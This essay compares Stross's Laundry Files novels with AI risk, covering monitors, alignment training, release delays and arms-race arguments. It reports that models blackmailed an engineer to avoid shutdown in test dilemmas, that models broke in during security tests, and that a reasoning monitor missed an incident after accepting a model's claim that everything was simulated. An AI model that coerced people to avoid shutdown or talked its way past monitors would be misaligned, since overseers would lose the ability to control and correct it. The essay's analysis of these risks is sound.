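The Laundry relies on binding to control what it summons, and *Down on the Farm* shows how this can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Matron, the creature in the hospital mainframe, has no authority to detain Bob because he is not a patient, so it arranges for him to become one. It has put a doctor, Renfield, under a compulsion, and she has prepared committal papers for her colleague to sign. Matron also sent the letter of complaint that brought Bob to the hospital. It wants revenge and freedom, which require an undamaged human brain for it to move into. Bob escapes by cutting the power.

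Companies bind models in this way with equipment such as sealed test environments, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitors. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. But one of its newer monitors, tested on the same incidents, failed in a way that recalls Renfield. It reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. In the Mythos 5 case, it accepted the argument that everything was simulated and missed the incident. Anthropic concludes that secure equipment is only one layer of defence and that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

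One of Stross's characters would meet that standard. In *The Fuller Memorandum*, Bob's frightening boss, James Angleton, turns out to be the Eater of Souls, a being that the Laundry's predecessors bound into a human body decades earlier. The reviewer in Grand Central Arena's *On My Shelves* describes the memorandum of the title as an account of his capture and how his captors meant to use him. Cultists also want to use him. They kidnap Bob to bind the Eater of Souls into Bob's body, but fail because it is already bound into Angleton's.

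By then the binding hardly matters, because Angleton shares the Laundry's aims and has picked up British values. In *Down on the Farm*, which Stross published two years before revealing that Angleton is a bound being, Angleton gives Bob the manual for Matron's power supply and so helps to switch off Matron, who is also bound. Angleton dies in *The Rhesus Chart*, in the Laundry's fight against two elder vampires.

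By contrast, Mo, who by then has joined the Laundry and married Bob, carries a bone violin as a weapon and calls it Lecter. In *The Annihilation Score* (2015), it increasingly asserts a will of its own and sends her dreams. The Kara.Reviews review of the novel calls the violin semi-sentient and says the book emphasizes Mo's fear of what carrying it will do to her. The police force Mo to take part in a plan to use magic to make the British public law-abiding. The plan would actually release a being called the King in Yellow. Mo stops it with the help of her staff and destroys the violin.

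Alignment training is an attempt to get an Angleton, but it is hard to know whether it has worked in situations nobody has tested. Kutasov and colleagues started from an earlier finding that, in fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Giving advice is a different task from facing such a dilemma, so the model had probably learned something more general than the right answers to familiar dilemmas. However, the evidence comes from older models and invented situations.

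Seven months later, Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier paper, in which one method carried over and another didn't, but if Lindsey is right, failure to carry over is common. The break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September also suggest this. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, partly because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

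The Laundry could judge Angleton on some seventy years of service. Even a long record doesn't prove that something can be trusted, since Mo had carried the violin for years before it turned on her. But AI developers rarely have a long record for a model. When Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5, it was already testing Mythos 5.1.

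## The coming apocalypse and the secret agency: what fits and what misleads

The Laundry is short of time too. From the second story on, its staff expect CASE NIGHTMARE GREEN, the return of the elder gods. Stross told Lightspeed that he dropped the codename into "The Concrete Jungle" as a throwaway and began building on it two books later, in *The Fuller Memorandum*. That may be why he gives more than one cause for the gods' return.

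### Stars and computers

In the Lightspeed interview, the apocalypse is coming because the stars are moving into the right alignment for the gods' return. In his primer, Stross instead blames the spread of computing machinery, including human brains, for eating holes in the structure of reality. He calls this a runaway feedback loop. As it proceeds, magic gets easier and amateurs discover powers they didn't know they had. Since magic is computation, using it presumably makes more holes.

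Stross's story *Overtime* (2009) includes both causes of the apocalypse. Bob Howard, on night duty at the office over Christmas, reasons that brains are computing devices, that there are too many people, and that the stars are right. He describes the apocalypse as a window of about seventy years. By the agency's latest calculation, it opened nine months ago, when everyone thought they had a few years left.

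Stross doesn't divide the blame between the stars and computing in any of these places. The seventy-year limit suggests that the stars matter, because nobody expects computers to disappear at the end of it. The ending he first planned suggests that computing matters too. According to TV Tropes, an artificial cold virus was going to resolve the crisis by repeatedly reinfecting people and giving them brain fog. Reducing people's ability to think would make sense if too much thinking contributed to the crisis, but it would be an odd remedy if the stars alone were responsible. Stross had to drop the idea when COVID-19 arrived. The simplest reading is that the stars determine when the crisis comes and computing makes it worse.

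*Overtime* also best illustrates a danger that nobody intends. On Christmas Eve, hundreds of millions of children call Santa Claus, and something hungry from a very cold universe answers by starting down the Laundry's chimney. No child has done anything wrong, and no single child's call would have mattered without the others.

The decline happens in stages across the novels. Vampires appear in *The Rhesus Chart*, and ordinary people develop superpowers in *The Annihilation Score*. In *The Nightmare Stacks*, elves invade Yorkshire from their own ruined world. Britain loses a major city and several airliners, and the Laundry can no longer hide. At the end of *The Delirium Brief*, what is left of the agency overthrows the government. By *The Labyrinth Index*, the Laundry's American counterpart has made the public forget that the United States has a president. Blue Book Balloon notes in a review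 of *The Regicide Report*, the last book, that readers are still left guessing how the apocalypse will go on, while a warped sort of normal life continues.

SF Encyclopedia calls the coming apocalypse the occult equivalent of increasingly catastrophic climate change. The entry is too short to argue for this reading, but it is easy to support. In both cases, the damage builds up gradually from things nearly everyone does, and then causes more damage. The politicians in *The Delirium Brief* care more about opinion polls and short-term damage control than about the threat. Only the alignment of the stars doesn't fit, because people don't cause it as they do climate change.

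### Is it an AI apocalypse?

The catastrophe in Stross's *Burn Time* involved machines, but the Laundry seems to classify machine disasters separately. TV Tropes lists a family of disasters called CASE NIGHTMARE RAINBOW. RED is an invasion from another universe, and YELLOW is a "hard technical singularity", in which "the toasters come alive and try to eat us". Kara.Reviews' *The Nightmare Stacks* also mentions RED, in connection with the elves, but the only evidence for YELLOW is the fan wiki, and Stross's primer lists neither. If the wiki is right, Stross thought about a machine apocalypse, gave it a different colour from GREEN and treated it as a joke. GREEN would then not be his AI scenario, though it could still resemble the real one.

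The metaphor fits best in how risk rises with use. One person who lets an AI agent handle their email adds very little danger, but a billion people relying on similar systems could add a good deal without any of them choosing it. The leading companies also use their models to help develop the next ones, which creates a feedback loop. Anthropic is experimenting with a way to slow this loop slightly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

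The stars are the part of the metaphor that fits worst. Nobody in the Laundry can postpone their alignment, whereas identifiable companies decide when to train their AI models, and governments decide what to allow. In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and AI alignment. He said no incident had forced the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

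In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the delay. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against a world in which Anthropic carried on. But a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have no obligation to wait.

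So people set the timetable, but probably no single company can. That makes AI more like climate change than like the stars, which no treaty could move. One country that cuts its emissions doesn't cool the planet by much, but people usually conclude that other countries have to cut theirs too, not that warming is inevitable. Similarly, an agreement that bound every leading developer might delay the timetable by far more than three days.

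Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such a crisis is approaching. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI's effects to spread over decades because people and institutions change slowly, and they cite electricity as a precedent. Electric power hardly showed in the productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, partly because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what organisations do with it, so new results in mathematics don't refute their forecast.

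Some dangers, though, can arise before AI is widely adopted. The break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September happened in its own security tests, so caution among the company's customers would not have prevented them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a mistake in a test set-up is the kind of failure that engineers in other industries have learned to prevent. The disagreement is about whether such failures will stay small enough to learn from. A slow change can still include sudden events, as in Stross's series, where the window lasts seventy years and the British government falls about five years after it opens.

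### Secrecy and the job offer

For most of the series, the Laundry protects people by keeping them ignorant, which is why it sends Bob to wipe the mathematician's proof. According to the Kirkus review of *The Apocalypse Codex*, anyone who stumbles on the agency's existence is either forced to join or quietly eliminated. By Bob's time the Laundry mostly recruits them, which TV Tropes attributes to regret over the murder of Turing.

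Forcing people to work for the agency is kinder than killing them, but it fills the office with people who have nothing to do. On his Christmas rounds, Bob walks through the old typing pool, where surplus recruits hold meetings to manage the complexity of having so many recruits. The agency also makes mistakes. In *A Conventional Boy*, it arrests a teenager in 1984 after mistaking his *Dungeons & Dragons* games for real magic, and it holds him for decades. During that time he learns some real magic from the cultists locked up with him.

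The Laundry's plan of recruiting anyone who discovers the dangerous mathematics would not work for AI. It might work for an idea that occurs to one person every few years, but AI is a commercial product that more than a billion people use. Researchers have published most of the basic methods, and anyone can download some quite capable models. Companies openly recruit the people who know how to build the best ones. A modern Laundry would do better to watch the data centres, which are much harder to conceal than a proof, although somebody can copy a trained model like any other file.

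In the novels, secrecy leaves everyone outside the agency unprepared, and that problem carries over to AI. When the Laundry becomes public in *The Delirium Brief*, ministers learn about a threat to the species and see an opportunity for privatisation. The publisher's synopsis, on Worlds Without End, mentions the "potential shareholder value" in the agency's knowledge. The ministers have had almost no time to learn what the agency is for, because it kept itself secret. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection to keeping powerful AI in a few approved hands, which they think would concentrate power and make society more brittle. They would rather help many institutions prepare for accidents and attacks.

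### The cameras

In "The Concrete Jungle", the danger comes from the Laundry's own defences. Somebody has turned a cow to stone and left it among the concrete cows of Milton Keynes, a real group of sculptures. Bob learns from secret files that the government has worked out how to use a programmable chip to imitate the gaze of a gorgon, which turns people to stone in Greek myth. The government has arranged for Britain's security cameras to carry the software, to defend the country when the Old Ones return. As TV Tropes points out, this means any camera that can see a person can already kill them.

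Bob investigates with a police detective, Josephine Sullivan, and finds most of the software's developers dead in front of their own cameras. The culprit is a manager at the Laundry who wants to discredit Bob's boss, Angleton, by making it look as though he has let a secret programme leak. Her subordinates have killed people to cover their tracks. She uses a software-licensing audit as a pretext to load the gorgon program into the cameras in the Laundry's own building. While Bob and Sullivan break in to pull out the internet connection, Angleton defeats her at the meeting that was supposed to remove him, because she hadn't understood whom he really reported to.

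This plot has no demon, but it may be more useful for thinking about AI than any of the summonings. The cameras, like the nuclear bomb that the frost giant hoped to feed on, are a precaution that nearly destroys the people who took it. Some AI precautions carry a similar risk. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software so that they can be repaired can also find them for an attacker, which is why Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations. Selection keeps out strangers, but it may not stop an insider with a grudge and plausible paperwork, like the manager in the story.

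Alignment doesn't solve this problem by itself, since a system that faithfully does what its authorised user intends is what she would have wanted. The usual safeguards against insiders are a second person's approval, records that the user can't delete, and inspectors who don't report to the same boss. These are hard to combine with extreme secrecy, which also meant that the public could hardly object to the cameras because nobody had told them what the cameras did.

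### A lesser monster

In *The Delirium Brief*, an American preacher who serves a being much worse than Nyarlathotep covertly gains control of the British government. The Laundry's Senior Auditor, who has kept part of the agency running after its dissolution, responds by helping Nyarlathotep into power. Mandelo (2017), reviewing the novel, describes this as choosing a lesser evil to avoid total destruction, and finds it terrifying.

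The new Prime Minister calls himself Fabian Everyman. In a passage from *The Labyrinth Index* that Letson (2019) quotes, he sees humanity the way "we might regard a hive of bees". He needs worshippers, which gives him a reason to keep people alive but not to respect them. Taylor (2026), in *Books*, reproduces a passage in which a character asks him why he wants to bring back the death penalty. He replies that there haven't been enough human sacrifices lately.

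Stross (2018), in an excerpt from *The Labyrinth Index*, shows how decent people get used to this. Mhari Murphy, one of the bankers who became vampires, has to find blood for the agency's other vampires, and whoever supplies it dies, because the parasites eat the donor's brain. She used to collect it from patients who were already dying. Under the new government she draws it from a prisoner whom the courts have condemned for talking about killing the Prime Minister. She knows how bad this is, but her staff will starve without the blood, and she tells herself that "one does what one must to survive". When the Prime Minister asks at Downing Street for a plan to suppress the monotheistic religions, Mhari watches his chief of staff and copies her reactions.

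Britain has reasons to accept the bargain. According to TV Tropes, the Prime Minister swears on his true name to protect Britain, though only from threats other than himself. The Black Chamber, the Laundry's American counterpart, plans to put Cthulhu in charge of the United States so that the country can survive, which gives Britain another reason to keep its own monster. But nobody can cancel the arrangement. In *The Regicide Report*, the Senior Auditor stops the Prime Minister from becoming even more powerful, but the Prime Minister kills him for it and stays in office.

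Some AI developers make a similar argument. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. As in *The Delirium Brief*, the choice is between a danger in fairly responsible hands and the same or a greater danger in worse hands.

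Anthropic's bet differs from the Senior Auditor's in two large ways. Anthropic hopes to give Claude a good character, while the Senior Auditor can't change Nyarlathotep's. That makes Anthropic's bet better than his if the training works. The second difference counts against Anthropic. The Senior Auditor's worse monster is coming whatever he does, but when a company builds powerful AI because others will, it gives them another reason to hurry.

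Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues this second point in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on Amodei's proposal that democracies should keep ahead of their rivals in AI. Tegmark writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to build AI that outperforms people a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control such a system and so everybody loses, no matter who finishes first. He was writing about countries, but his argument applies equally to companies.

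Being the most careful developer doesn't help if Tegmark is right about control, but who leads could matter a great deal if he is wrong or if the problem is solved in time. The training delay gives some support to both sides. Anthropic could hold back a leading model only because it had one, which fits its argument. But if the delay gains two or three days, the company has much less influence over the pace than its argument requires. That could change if competitors or governments follow its example. The forecasters made their estimate only days after the announcement.

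### Helping it along

Some people in the books know what is coming and decide to help. They reason that if the god is going to return anyway, nobody loses anything by hurrying him, and those who welcome him may get better treatment. Iris Carpenter, Bob's manager in *The Fuller Memorandum*, turns out to lead a cult of this kind, and the Laundry locks her up. It never talks her out of her beliefs, and a few books later it ends up acting on them when it needs her help to put her god into Downing Street. She is the chief of staff whose reactions Mhari copies.

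The cultists wrongly assume that a date settles everything else. Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive, people could still affect when it arrived, who built it and what precautions they took. Assuming that they can't is convenient for anyone who wants to build it, and the assumption helps make itself true because each developer can cite the others as a reason to continue. Michael Cuenco's description of AI executives as Lovecraftian cultists fits those who talk this way. It fits Amodei less well after November, because someone who thinks people can't control the timetable has no reason to postpone anything by six weeks.

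Bob is as sure as Iris that the god is coming. In the prologue to *The Fuller Memorandum*, which Random House Books prints on its page for the novel, he writes, "When he arrives I'll be waiting for him with a shotgun", and adds that he is keeping the last shell for himself. He isn't hopeful, but he doesn't see his certainty as a reason to cooperate.

In *Overtime*, Bob puts out stale mince pies for the monster beside the office incinerator and draws a protective circle around his feet. The ghost of an abolished forecasting department watches and tells him that he is doomed anyway. Bob reflects that such prophecies, like risk assessments, can fulfil themselves if people give them too much attention, so he ignores the ghost, and he survives.
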